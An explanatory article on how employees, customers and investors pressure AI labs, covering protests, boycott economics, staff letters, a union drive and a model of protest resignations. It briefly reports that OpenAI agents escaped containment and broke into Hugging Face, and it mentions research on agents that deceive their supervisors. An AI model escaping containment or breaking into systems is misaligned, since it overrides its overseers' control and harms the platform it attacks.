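# Pressure on AI companies through employees, customers and shareholders

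## How can pressure on a company change what it does?

Pressure on AI companies is the attempt to change how they build, sell or deploy artificial intelligence by acting on the employees, paying users, business and government buyers, and investors they depend on. The main targets are the frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose models. These companies all need labour, revenue, capital and a tolerable reputation, so people inside or outside them can exert pressure by withholding any of these or threatening to do so.

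### Who applies pressure, and what they ask for

On 19 November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sold shares to the public for the first time, and two different groups protested. About a hundred people gathered outside its San Francisco offices to denounce the race toward ever more powerful models, according to AFP's *We don’t want to die* (2026). *No Bailout for the AI Bubble, Anthropic IPO Protesters Say* (Hendrix, 2026) reported that the demonstrators at the Nasdaq exchange in New York came from climate groups, the AIDS campaign Act Up, the city's Democratic Socialists and a community organisation. They objected that pension savers would bear the losses if AI shares collapsed, and that Anthropic supplied the military. Police arrested at least four who tried to block the door, according to *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic’s IPO* (Wilkins, 2026).

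The protesters had little in common beyond their target. Safety campaign groups fear that AI systems will escape human control. Labour and civil rights groups care more about jobs, surveillance and war, and some of their members think talk of runaway machines distracts from these issues. Sofia Liguori, an engineer who resigned from Google DeepMind in October 2026 over military work, argued that attention to "rogue" models lets managers avoid responsibility for decisions they are making now, according to HR News' *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*. Investors also press companies, usually over financial risk and sometimes over conduct.

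Demands also differ in price. Five steps, from cheap to costly, cover most of what campaigners ask of an AI company:

1. Disclosure. In May 2026 OpenAI employees pressed their company to explain its ties to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political fund that can raise and spend without limit) that opposes restrictive AI rules, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*.
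2. Internal procedure. Whistleblower protection, audits and the staffing of safety teams are matters over which AI workers could bargain, in the view of Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*.
3. Limit on use. Liguori helped to organise a demonstration outside DeepMind's London office in February 2026, with banners reading "No AI in the kill chain".
4. Delayed release. A campaign at this step might ask OpenAI to keep a finished model from customers until outside testers have spent three months on it.
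5. Halt to training. In March 2026 the group Stop the AI Race marched on Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to demand a pause. One organiser, Michaël Trazzi, told reporters that AI able to automate AI research and improve itself could endanger the human race, as Futurism reported.

This order is approximate, because a ban on military use can cost a company with a large defence contract more than a month's delay, and a report is damaging if the company has to make an admission in it.

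### Exit, voice and private politics

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people can respond when an organisation they deal with goes wrong. They can leave, as when a customer buys elsewhere, an employee resigns or a shareholder sells, which he called exit. Or they can stay and object, which he called voice. People who leave don't have to persuade anyone, but managers may have to guess why they left. People who object tell managers the reason, though managers can ignore them. Managers are more likely to take a complaint seriously if the person making it could plausibly leave. But the people who care most are often the first to go, and the organisation then loses those most likely to complain.

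A dispute at Google in November 2026 involved both voice and exit. Google announced that from the following year it would cut off schools from its search engine if they switched off its Gemini AI tools. Mother Jones' *Google workers tell their employer not to punish schools* (2026) reports that hundreds of workers objected through a petition from the Alphabet Workers Union. They used their voice to warn of exit by customers, arguing that the policy would probably lead schools to shut out Google products altogether. New York, Los Angeles and Chicago, three of the largest school districts in the United States, were by then discussing other search engines. Management had acknowledged the petition but had not answered its demands.

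Liguori organised inside DeepMind for about a year and then left. She later thought the staff should have gone on strike. A strike falls between organising inside a company and leaving it, because workers withdraw their labour but keep their jobs and their say.

Pressure of this sort goes directly to the company rather than through a legislature. The political economist David Baron calls it private politics, a term he used in the title of *Private Politics, Corporate Social Responsibility, and Integrated Strategy* (2001). In *Going Head to Head*, Baron (2003) defined it as a strategic competition in which an activist tries to force a company to change without relying on lawmaking or law enforcement. The older approach, public politics, involves lobbying legislatures, petitioning agencies and going to court. Campaigners often turn to companies because they find that approach blocked. *Strategic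 Activism and Nonmarket Strategy* (Baron and Diermeier, 2005) quotes Michael Brune of the Rainforest Action Network, an American environmental group, as saying that companies had been more responsive to public opinion than certain legislatures.

Campaigners can try to change a company by pressing its customers. When Brune's group wanted the timber company Boise Cascade to stop logging old-growth forest, it went to Kinko's, Home Depot and Lowe's, all well-known retail chains. Once all three had promised to stop selling the wood, Boise Cascade faced losing part of its market and gave in. Baron and Diermeier call this a market campaign, as opposed to a direct one. The equivalent for an AI lab would be to press a bank or a school district that buys its models.

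Private politics can also be cooperative. Baron (2012) distinguishes confrontational activists, who threaten a company with a harmful campaign, from cooperative ones, who use their expertise to show it where it would benefit from a change.

### Four routes from a protest to a decision

AI companies look unusually vulnerable to losing staff. Astral Codex Ten argues that top researchers are worth tens of millions of dollars each and are nearly irreplaceable, so if a dozen threatened to walk out, the company would want to negotiate whatever the law required. The figure is a blogger's estimate and covers only the few people at the top of the field. Still, OpenAI employees have raised the threat of departures. Angry about the money that their president, Greg Brockman, had given to Leading the Future, they warned that it was damaging the company's reputation and could drive talent to rivals such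 as Anthropic. That account comes from Emarat Al Youm's *خوفاً من نزوح الكفاءات إلى "أنثروبيك* (2026), an Arabic summary of leaked messages first published by the news site Semafor.

Most people think of a boycott as working through lost revenue. In 1995 the environmental group Greenpeace campaigned against Shell's plan to sink the Brent Spar, a disused oil storage platform, in the North Sea. According to Baron, Shell's sales at German petrol stations fell by 20 to 30 percent and Shell dropped the plan. Drivers could easily avoid Shell because the next station sold much the same petrol. Switching from one chatbot subscription to another is about as easy, but switching is harder for a school district whose classrooms run on Google's laptops. The Rainforest Action Network avoids the word "boycott" altogether because it finds it too difficult to show a target that a campaign has hurt sales.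 It campaigns against the target's brand instead.

Pressure can also make it more expensive for a company to raise capital. Investors who expect trouble want a higher return, so the company gets less for each share it sells or pays more on each loan. Baron and Diermeier count this among the harms a campaign can do. The Nasdaq protest shows how much the effect depends on timing. Hendrix noted that Anthropic had priced its shares at $83 before the demonstration and that early demand looked strong. A protest on the morning of the sale comes too late to change what the company receives from it, though it might still affect later fundraising.

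Finally, activists can damage a company's reputation and make regulation more likely. In November 2026 Elliot Callender went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices to make the company stop using AI to improve AI. He counted on "bad press" and urged Californians to call their governor and ask for a legislative session on the subject, according to Tom's Hardware's *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*. Egorov and Harstad's *Private Politics and Public Regulation* models this kind of pressure as a game between a firm, activists and a possible regulator. If there is no regulator, activists keep up a costly boycott in the hope that the firm will regulate itself. If a regulator might step in, the firm regulates itself to forestall a law, while activists boycott to make a law more likely. An AI lab that announces a new safety rule may therefore be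 addressing legislators more than protesters.

### When a company gives way

Whichever route the harm takes, managers face the same comparison. A company gives way when the expected cost of resisting exceeds the cost of conceding. Baron and Diermeier put this into a formula. A campaign consists of a demand *x*<sub>D</sub>, a reward *r* if the company agrees and a harm *h* if it refuses. Write π(*x*<sub>0</sub>) for the company's profit under its present practices and π(*x*<sub>D</sub>) for its lower profit once it has met the demand. The company concedes if

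π(*x*<sub>D</sub>) + *r* ≥ π(*x*<sub>0</sub>) − *h*,

which is the same as

*h* + *r* ≥ π(*x*<sub>0</sub>) − π(*x*<sub>D</sub>).

The left side is the harm that the company avoids by agreeing, *h*, plus the reward it receives, *r*, such as public praise or a promise to leave it alone. The right side is the profit it gives up, including any business that a rival takes over (displacement, which has its own large literature). If each further unit of concession costs the company the same amount, η, the largest demand that a campaign can win is (*h* + *r*)/η. When campaigners offer no reward, doubling the harm doubles this maximum, and doubling the cost of concessions halves it.

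In practice, *h* is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. It includes only losses that the company would avoid by conceding. If subscribers are leaving because a rival's model is better, the lost revenue does not count, because giving in to protesters would not bring them back.

A hypothetical company has ten million subscribers who each pay $20 a month, of which $10 remains after the cost of serving them. Campaigners announce a boycott. Managers think there is a 50% chance that it catches on. If it does, they expect 150,000 subscribers to cancel for six months, which would cost the company $9 million. They also see smaller chances that researchers leave over the boycott or that it leads to an official inquiry. The company is not raising money this year, so managers add nothing to their estimate of the losses for the risk that capital becomes harder to raise.

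| If the company refuses | Loss if it happens | Chance | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelled subscriptions | $9 million | 50% | $4.5 million |
| Researchers leave | $20 million | 10% | $2 million |
| Official inquiry | $30 million | 5% | $1.5 million |
| Total | | | $8 million |

If the campaigners demand a published report on how the company tests its models, conceding costs perhaps $3 million in staff time and legal advice, so the company publishes. If they instead demand that it delay its next model by three months, it would lose $40 million of profit a month and another $30 million to a rival that launches first, $150 million in all. The company refuses, even though the boycott is just as strong. To win the delay through cancellations alone, with the other two risks unchanged, the boycott would have to make managers certain that more than 2.4 million people, about a quarter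 of all subscribers, would cancel for the six months.

Real managers have no such table, so they act on what they believe they would lose. The political scientist Joseph Luders made this comparison of losses central to his book on the American civil rights movement. Its last chapter, *Conclusion* (Luders 2012), argues that the relative size of the losses a movement imposes generally predicts how its target will respond. Turner and De Fazio, who apply his scheme, stress that the target responds to the losses it perceives, and that the movement, its opponents and the media all shape that perception. Targets typically accommodate a movement when disruption would cause them large losses and concession small ones, and resist in the opposite case. They vacillate when both losses would be large, and tend to do as their neighbours do when both would be small. A frontier lab whose researchers threatened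 to leave unless it stopped training would face large losses either way, so it would be among the targets that vacillate.

Some companies refuse on principle to give in to pressure, so campaigners look for those that are likely to. In Baron and Diermeier's model, the more likely a company is to give in, the harsher the campaign it faces. The Rainforest Action Network picked Ford over General Motors partly because Ford's chairman was known to sympathise with environmental causes. Similar reasoning may help explain why hunger strikers start with Anthropic, which has a reputation for being the stricter lab on safety.

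The reward, *r*, is the other complication. A promise to leave the company alone matters to the company only if the campaigner can keep it, and no group can promise on behalf of the others. If Anthropic had satisfied the crowd in San Francisco, the crowd at the Nasdaq would still have been there. For the frontier labs, *r* is probably close to zero, so campaigners can offer little except to stop the harm they themselves do to the company.

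### Concession, compliance and cause

A concession is a change that a company announces in response to pressure. Compliance is making that change. A company may concede without complying because announcing a change costs little and can end a campaign within days, while most of the cost of keeping the promise comes later, after the protests have ended. That cost can also rise in the meantime. Ford pledged to improve the fuel economy of its sport utility vehicles by 25 percent by 2005, but gave up the goal when demand for large ones surged.

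OpenAI's dealings with the super PAC Leading the Future show that a concession can be only partial. On 1 June 2026, after the staff complaints, the company published a statement that it did not direct the super PAC's activities. Some employees were pleased. Transformer then found that the statement left out that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, had advised on the fund's creation. The director of an affiliated group had also described OpenAI as one of his funders, although both OpenAI and the super PAC deny that the company ever paid. Brockman and his wife later dropped a planned second donation of $25 million, but they had already given the first $25 million. In late October the fund was still spending millions on at least 48 congressional races, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026).

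The headline of Lovely (2026), *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, credits the employees. Brockman himself said the super PAC had become a "distraction" at OpenAI, according to Marketplace's *AI spending takes center stage ahead of midterms* (2026). Both accounts could be true if the distraction was largely the staff's anger. But a change that follows a campaign can always have another cause, and four are worth checking each time.

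When a company does what campaigners asked, something other than their pressure may be the cause. The company may be responding to an incident. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped containment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so any safety measure OpenAI adopted that autumn has an obvious explanation besides protest. A law, in force or expected, can also lead to the change, and companies sometimes present what a statute will soon require as a response to critics. These causes are hard to separate because the campaign may have helped bring about the law. Competition can also lead a company to change, when a rival already offers what the campaigners want and customers have come to expect it. Or the company may have planned the change before the first petition and announced it at a convenient moment.

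The best way to start judging whether a campaign changed a company's decision is to check the dates. If an internal document from before the campaign already scheduled the change, the campaign almost certainly didn't cause it. Messages in which managers weigh the threat suggest that it did, as does a concession that follows the wording of the demand. If similar companies that the campaigners left alone made the same change at the same time, the campaign was probably not the cause.

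That comparison can mislead, because companies also give in before anyone attacks them. Baron likens the effect to a president's veto, which shapes many more bills than the president vetoes. Lowe's agreed to the Rainforest Action Network's terms before the group had run any advertisements against it. Someone searching the newspapers for a campaign against Lowe's would have found nothing, and might well have attributed the new policy to the company's good will.

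## When have employees of AI companies changed a decision by acting together?

Technical staff can hurt an AI lab faster than customers or shareholders can, because they are so hard to replace. Much of what they know is not written down, and rival labs would hire them at once. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind worries so much about losing researchers that it has had no layoffs in years. Steinhorn's sources were union supporters, who had a reason to think themselves irreplaceable. They also argued that the field moves too fast for the company to train substitutes, because a model may be obsolete by the time a recruit has learned to work on it. A lab can reassign staff to cover for one researcher who resigns, but not for a whole team that leaves together.

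The way researchers are paid weakens this power. They receive much of their pay in shares that vest, or become theirs in stages over several years, and those who leave early usually forfeit the shares that haven't vested. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were both planning to sell shares to the public, according to The Irish Times, so employees who asked for a pause in development were putting their own wealth at risk. After a listing the effect can reverse, because employees who have sold a few million dollars' worth of shares can more easily risk their jobs by opposing the company.

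Steinhorn partly blames stock pay for the weakness of unions in the industry. In the United States, 3.7 percent of workers in computer and mathematical jobs belong to a union, compared with about 10 percent in other jobs. Layoffs show staff that a company can do without them, but also give them a reason to organise. Steinhorn finds that interest in unions has grown at Meta, Google and Microsoft since jobs there became less secure.

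AI itself may turn out to be the most serious limit on employees' leverage, because a strike by programmers would do little to stop a lab whose models could carry on programming. In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the company's code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, expects lab employees to lose their leverage over time and urges them to use it now, and DeepMind's organisers give the same reason for hurrying. For a while, though, automation could increase employees' leverage, because losing one of the few people who supervise a large amount of automated work would hurt a lab more than losing one of the many who used to do it by hand.

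### Project Maven and the pledge that followed

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against the company's part in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract expire and published its AI Principles. In them it promised not to develop technologies designed to cause harm, or to enable surveillance that violated international norms, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. The protest had won a limit on use that went well beyond the one contract. The limit was also fairly cheap to grant, because Google gave up only future revenue by letting the contract expire instead of breaking it.

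The written promise lasted less than seven years. In February 2025 Alphabet, Google's parent company, removed the pledge not to use AI for purposes such as weapons development, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which cites reporting by WIRED. Nothing had obliged Alphabet to keep the pledge, because it was company policy that managers could rewrite once they no longer feared the reaction. The employees who had won it had no right to a say in its removal. Some staff had taken their jobs partly because of it. One DeepMind researcher told WIRED that when they joined, the company "made a big deal about the principles".

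### OpenAI's staff bring back their chief executive

The largest action by AI employees, as a share of the workforce, took place at OpenAI in November 2023, after the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Within days, about 700 of roughly 770 employees had signed a letter saying that they might leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Altman returned less than a week after his dismissal, with a largely new board.

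Almost everything favoured the signers. Microsoft's offer removed the usual risk of a mass resignation, that the first people to leave may end up alone and out of work. Staff shares normally discourage defiance, but this time they encouraged it because they would have lost most of their value if the company had collapsed. Much of senior management also supported the employees. The directors faced losing nearly the whole workforce if they refused, whereas agreeing would mainly mean giving up their own seats.

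The episode shows how much power a lab's staff can have, but it gives little evidence of whether they would use that power for safety. The letter contained no safety demand. It forced out most of the directors who had just overruled the chief executive, and a board that saw this happen will probably hesitate to restrain a chief executive again.

### The letters on military use in 2026

In February 2026, the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to let it use Claude for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and Anthropic refused. Employees of Google and OpenAI responded with an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", which asked their own leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together" in refusing the same two uses, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. The signers believed that the Pentagon was trying to divide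 the companies by telling each that the others would give in. They pointed out that this works only if nobody knows where the others stand, so the letter publicly listed signers from both companies.

Early on, The Decoder counted nearly 50 signers at OpenAI and 175 at Google. By 28 February there were 93 at OpenAI and 573 at Google, according to *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026), and TechRadar later put the total at almost a thousand. The signers were a small share of each company's staff. OpenAI's 93 were about 1 percent of the staff it had that summer. More than 100 Google AI employees wrote separately to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, who had voiced support for Anthropic's position.

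OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed and seemingly accepted terms that Anthropic had rejected, as Fortune (2026) reported in March. Some employees of Google and OpenAI then supported Anthropic in court with an amicus brief, a submission from people who are not parties to the case. They signed in a personal capacity, and by then their employers had little reason to object.

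Google's staff tried again in April. More than 560 of them asked Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, to refuse all classified work, according to ICTbusiness' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use*. The signers included more than 20 directors, vice-presidents and senior researchers from DeepMind. They made the demand this broad because the military keeps classified networks cut off from the public internet, so Google's employees could not find out whether the military was using their models for surveillance or autonomous weapons.

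Google still signed an agreement that lets the Pentagon use its AI for "any lawful use", according to Engadget's *Google's Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize*. The terms reportedly rule out domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control", which sounds close to what the February signers wanted. But Google has no right to veto what the military does with the models, so it could do little if the Pentagon interpreted "appropriate" loosely. It is also unclear whether the staff deserve credit for the wording, because other AI companies signed similar deals in the same round, including some whose employees, as far as anyone has reported, had organised no letter.

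### Does Pacing the Frontier count as pressure?

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of the main American labs published a statement called Pacing the Frontier. Two non-profit groups, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, organised it, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*. The signers wrote that AI companies believed they could be close to automating AI research. They warned that progress might then be too fast for anyone to understand or control the resulting systems, while competition kept every company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

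The statement had 1,134 signers on its first day. A copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) shows 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta, with 267 signers withholding their names. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported the figure in its title a day later, and Willison gave a total of 1,324 by early August. About 86 percent of those 1,324 had signed by the end of the first day, which suggests that the organisers recruited privately and published the statement once they had enough signers.

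How large a share of the industry is this? Andrew Trask, whom thezvi quotes, divided the number of signers on the site by the number of employees on LinkedIn:

| Company | Share who signed | Employees on LinkedIn | Signers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
| All three | 4% | 26,259 | 1,095 |

The share for Google DeepMind is too high because its signers include people from elsewhere in Google, such as a security officer at Google Cloud, while the headcount seems to cover only DeepMind. The overall share probably understates support among the people who build the models, because LinkedIn's headcount also includes lawyers, recruiters and sales staff. If half of the 26,259 employees do technical work, and nearly all the signers came from that half, about 8 percent of technical staff signed. Support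 was higher among the best-known researchers, according to thezvi. Even so, it was far below the 90 percent of OpenAI's staff who signed in 2023.

The statement probably didn't put any pressure on the companies. The signers asked nothing of their employers and did not threaten to withhold anything. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they didn't want a pause. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the statement, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed it, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios. The companies gave up almost nothing by agreeing, so their agreement is no evidence that they feared their staff.

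Critics pointed out that asking Washington to act was comfortable for the labs. "It is their company. They could just stop," wrote Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signers' text argued that a lab that stops alone gives up its lead to a rival. That is a fair argument against halting training alone, but a much weaker one against steps that would set a lab back less, such as letting outsiders inspect its automated research. A company could take such steps alone, and the signers could have demanded them alongside their request to Washington.

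One of thezvi's readers argued that open letters work when they put pressure on a company's own management, as in 2023, and expected little from a letter aimed at government policy. Another, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, thought such statements very useful, because officials who know they don't understand AI need credible people to point to before they act. If that reader is right, the statement could still affect the labs through a law, though such a law is unlikely to hurt companies that helped write the request.

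Meta's signers, unlike those at Anthropic and OpenAI, were publicly contradicting their chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. On the day Meta's chief scientist signed, Zuckerberg complained that the rival labs' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". The statement gave employees at Anthropic and OpenAI only an official endorsement, which they can quote if their company later lobbies against the tools it asked for.

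### From asking Washington to asking the boss

Six weeks later, some employees did turn to their own executives. In the days after Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned publicly on 8 September, AI workers urged the heads of their companies to pause development until they had proper safeguards. The Irish Times, in a report from the New York Times, attributes this account to six employees. How many people took part is unknown, but a pause is the most expensive demand on the scale.

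The executives were sympathetic but conceded very little. Altman told an employee meeting that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside rival labs. On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace, which Altman, Elon Musk and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis soon backed. But a promise to slow down with others requires nothing of a company until the others agree, and the companies feared that such an agreement would break antitrust law. OpenAI had already paused some training that summer, before these appeals, and Altman attributed the pause to the Hugging Face breach.

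The same week, Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff. It began as a side project, and its stated purpose is to help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments". That would address compliance, which is where the Maven victory failed. Unlike a petition, a standing group could monitor whether a company keeps its commitments. It would still need members prepared to act when a promise lapsed, and nobody yet knows how many such members the coalition has.

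### The union at Google DeepMind

DeepMind's London staff are trying to form a union so that they have a permanent say in company decisions. The drive began in February 2025, when Alphabet removed its weapons pledge. In spring 2026, DeepMind employees in the Communication Workers Union voted 98 percent in favor of seeking recognition, according to the union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). Recognition would oblige the company to negotiate with the union on behalf of the staff. The result is weaker evidence of staff support than it looks, because only existing union members took part. As of May, there had been no vote among DeepMind employees in general (Fortune, 2026).

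The organisers want Google to promise not to develop technology whose main purpose is to injure people. They also want an independent ethics body and the right to refuse projects on moral grounds, according to Engadget. If they win recognition, they intend to demand that Google back out of its contracts with the American and Israeli militaries.

Google turned down voluntary union recognition in May but offered talks through Acas, a public mediation service, according to Morningstar's *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*. The talks went badly, and a union official, John Chadfield, complained that management had sent the matter to its personnel department, which treated it as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google says it acted in good faith throughout and listened to staff on both sides. In early November it agreed to let a different union, Prospect,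 recruit in its British offices, but only after a new law had given unions a right to enter workplaces, according to *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026).

On 12 November the Communication Workers Union and another union, Unite, applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that settles disputes over union recognition. They asked it to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot whose result would bind the company. Bot Mutiny puts the number of staff covered at about 1,000, while Steinhorn says 1,200. On 1 December she said the vote was coming soon, and the organisers hoped more than half of the office would take part.

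The staff could win the ballot and still have no legal right to discuss a military contract. Management argues that the union could negotiate over matters such as hours and holiday pay, but not over which contracts and technologies employees work on. British law partly supports this argument, because an employer forced to recognise a union must bargain over pay, hours and holidays, but anything further needs its consent. But the staff would have an organisation that could ballot for a strike over pay, and a company that wanted to avoid a strike might agree to talk about other things.

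The organisers hope that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic in Britain will copy them. One organiser told Steinhorn that people in the United States worry more about AI's risk to humanity's survival than about military contracts, and that this worry might be enough to start a union movement there. The organiser also thought Anthropic's staff were especially loyal to their chief executive, though some were becoming interested in organising.

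### What the successes share

| Action | Demand | Who joined | Response | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven protest, 2018 | Leave a Pentagon drone project | Thousands at Google | Google let the contract expire and published principles | Alphabet dropped the weapons pledge in February 2025 |
| OpenAI letter, November 2023 | Reinstate Altman and replace the board | About 700 of 770 staff | The board gave in within a week | Yes, Altman was still in charge in autumn 2026 |
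| "We Will Not Be Divided", February 2026 | Refuse two military uses | Almost 1,000 at Google and OpenAI | Both companies made deals with the Pentagon | No firm concession |
| Letter to Pichai, April 2026 | Refuse all classified work | More than 560 at Google | Google signed a classified deal | No concession |
| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | Nothing from the companies | 1,324, about 4% of staff at the three main labs | Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it | Nothing to keep |
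| Appeals for a pause, September 2026 | Halt development until safeguards exist | Unknown | Executives agreed to slow down if rivals did | Depends on a joint agreement |
| DeepMind union drive, 2025 onwards | Recognition, then a say over military work | 98% in a vote of union members, total unknown | Google refused voluntary recognition | Ballot pending |

Only the first two efforts clearly worked. The complaints by OpenAI staff about the super PAC Leading the Future were a partial success, since Greg Brockman dropped his second donation after them. The number of employees involved doesn't explain these results on its own. Nearly everyone at OpenAI signed the letter in 2023, but the Maven protesters were a minority in a very large company, and the super PAC's critics may have been fewer still.

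In all three cases the employees objected to one particular decision, and the people they addressed could reverse it within days or let it lapse. Agreeing also required little of them compared with the trouble the staff could cause. Google gave up one renewal, Brockman kept $25 million of his own money, and OpenAI's investors were better off once the board had yielded. The employees who signed the military letters of 2026 asked for more, because Google would have had to turn away a government customer whose business its rivals were accepting. They also applied less pressure, since they appealed to their leaders and did not threaten to leave.

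None of the successes involved catastrophic risk. On safety, employees have instead asked for a general slowdown, which no executive can deliver alone, or asked the government for help. Nobody seems to have tried a narrower safety demand. For example, the staff preparing a particular model for release could refuse to work on the launch until outside testers have examined it. That would delay the release by a few weeks, and managers could agree to it without waiting for a rival or the government.

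## Does resigning in protest achieve more than staying?

An employee who can't find enough colleagues to act with can still resign alone. The usual objection is that the lab will hire someone else to do the same work, so resigning changes very little. But this replacement argument also weakens the case for staying, because if a newcomer would do everything the employee does, the employee isn't making much difference by being there.

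### Adding up a resignation

Whether a resignation makes AI safer depends on four quantities. Let *w* be the risk that the employee's work adds over a year, which is negative for work that makes AI safer. A replacement would do a share *r* of that work. The public signal that the resignation sends does an amount of good *s*, and the employee gives up influence inside the company worth *i*. Leaving helps if

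*w*(1 − *r*) + *s* − *i* > 0.

Anna and Ben are invented employees of a frontier lab. Anna is a safety researcher who works on catching AI agents that deceive their supervisors, and she has a say in whether a model is ready for release. Ben is an engineer who makes training runs more efficient, and managers seldom ask his opinion on anything else. The points in the table are arbitrary units of risk.

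| | Anna, safety researcher | Ben, capabilities engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Risk that the work adds in a year | −10 | +10 |
| Share that a replacement would do | 60% | 90% |
| Effect of withdrawing the work | −4 | +1 |
| Public signal | +1 | +1 |
| Influence lost | −3 | −0.5 |
| Total | −6 | +1.5 |

On these figures, Anna should stay and Ben should resign, though his resignation would achieve little. Ben's total depends mostly on how easily the lab can replace him, and would rise to 5.5 if the best available recruit could do only half his work. Anna's depends more on her influence. Even if her replacement did her research just as well, her total would be −2, because the replacement might not object at the release meeting.

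A strong enough signal can reverse Anna's answer. The signal's value is the chance that her resignation changes a decision, multiplied by what the change is worth. If the change is worth 200 points, Anna's single point for the signal implies a 0.5 percent chance, and she would break even at 3.5 percent. Nobody can tell those two chances apart in advance, so people who agree about everything else can still disagree about whether she should resign.

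The most disputed number is Ben's +10, which assumes that faster progress at his lab is harmful. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, said the company believes that if it doesn't develop advanced AI first, someone else will do so without adequate safeguards, according to The Indian Express' *‘Gambling with our lives’*. This applies the replacement argument to companies. An engineer who accepts it will think that helping the most careful lab stay ahead reduces risk, which makes Ben's +10 a negative number.

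AI may also be making engineers like Ben easier to replace. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, informally polled and interviewed Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model. They estimated that it made them around 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. People are poor judges of their own productivity, but even a small part of that gain would let Ben's colleagues cover for him quickly. AI would help less with replacing the researchers who have the best ideas. METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to a post by the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

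The effect of a resignation also depends on what the employee does next. An engineer who moves to a rival withdraws no labor from the industry as a whole. Anthropic's seven co-founders had all worked at OpenAI, and they say they left to build a safety-first company, according to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*. Their departure was probably the most consequential in the industry so far, and it added another frontier lab to the race.

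### Who urges staff to leave, and who urges them to stay

Part of the case for leaving is that safety researchers make a lab look respectable. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) describes a debate in which Liron Shapira, an AI safety commentator, made a version of this argument. Shapira accepted that Anthropic's employees are genuinely worried, but he thought the company made the safety problem look manageable by building AI anyway, and that this "makes it okay for anybody to build AI". He did not call on staff to quit, but an employee who agrees with him has a reason to, because sincere researchers are a large part of what makes the company convincing. His opponent, Rob Miles, thought Anthropic was well placed to handle the problem, although he would have preferred that nobody was moving towards superintelligence.

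Pamela Mishkin argued for staying when she announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, two days after Coxon resigned. She acknowledged that people at AI companies might be wondering whether to leave too, and asked those who remained to consider "how to use your leverage in staying", The Irish Times reported. The careers charity 80,000 Hours has for years recommended safety jobs at the labs more readily than jobs that speed up capabilities. That advice is consistent with the totals for Anna and Ben. Coxon himself asked researchers at the labs to "call for different conditions", according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*.

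Employees can also change employer and say exactly why. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell this to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he claims, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Amodei has an interest in believing this, since it implies that his company's growth is good for everyone's safety. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also worries that some candidates name a practice mainly to show that they would fit in. Still, a company that learns which practice led a recruit to turn it down knows what to change, and it can't learn that from many resignation letters.

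### OpenAI in 2024, and two letters in February 2026

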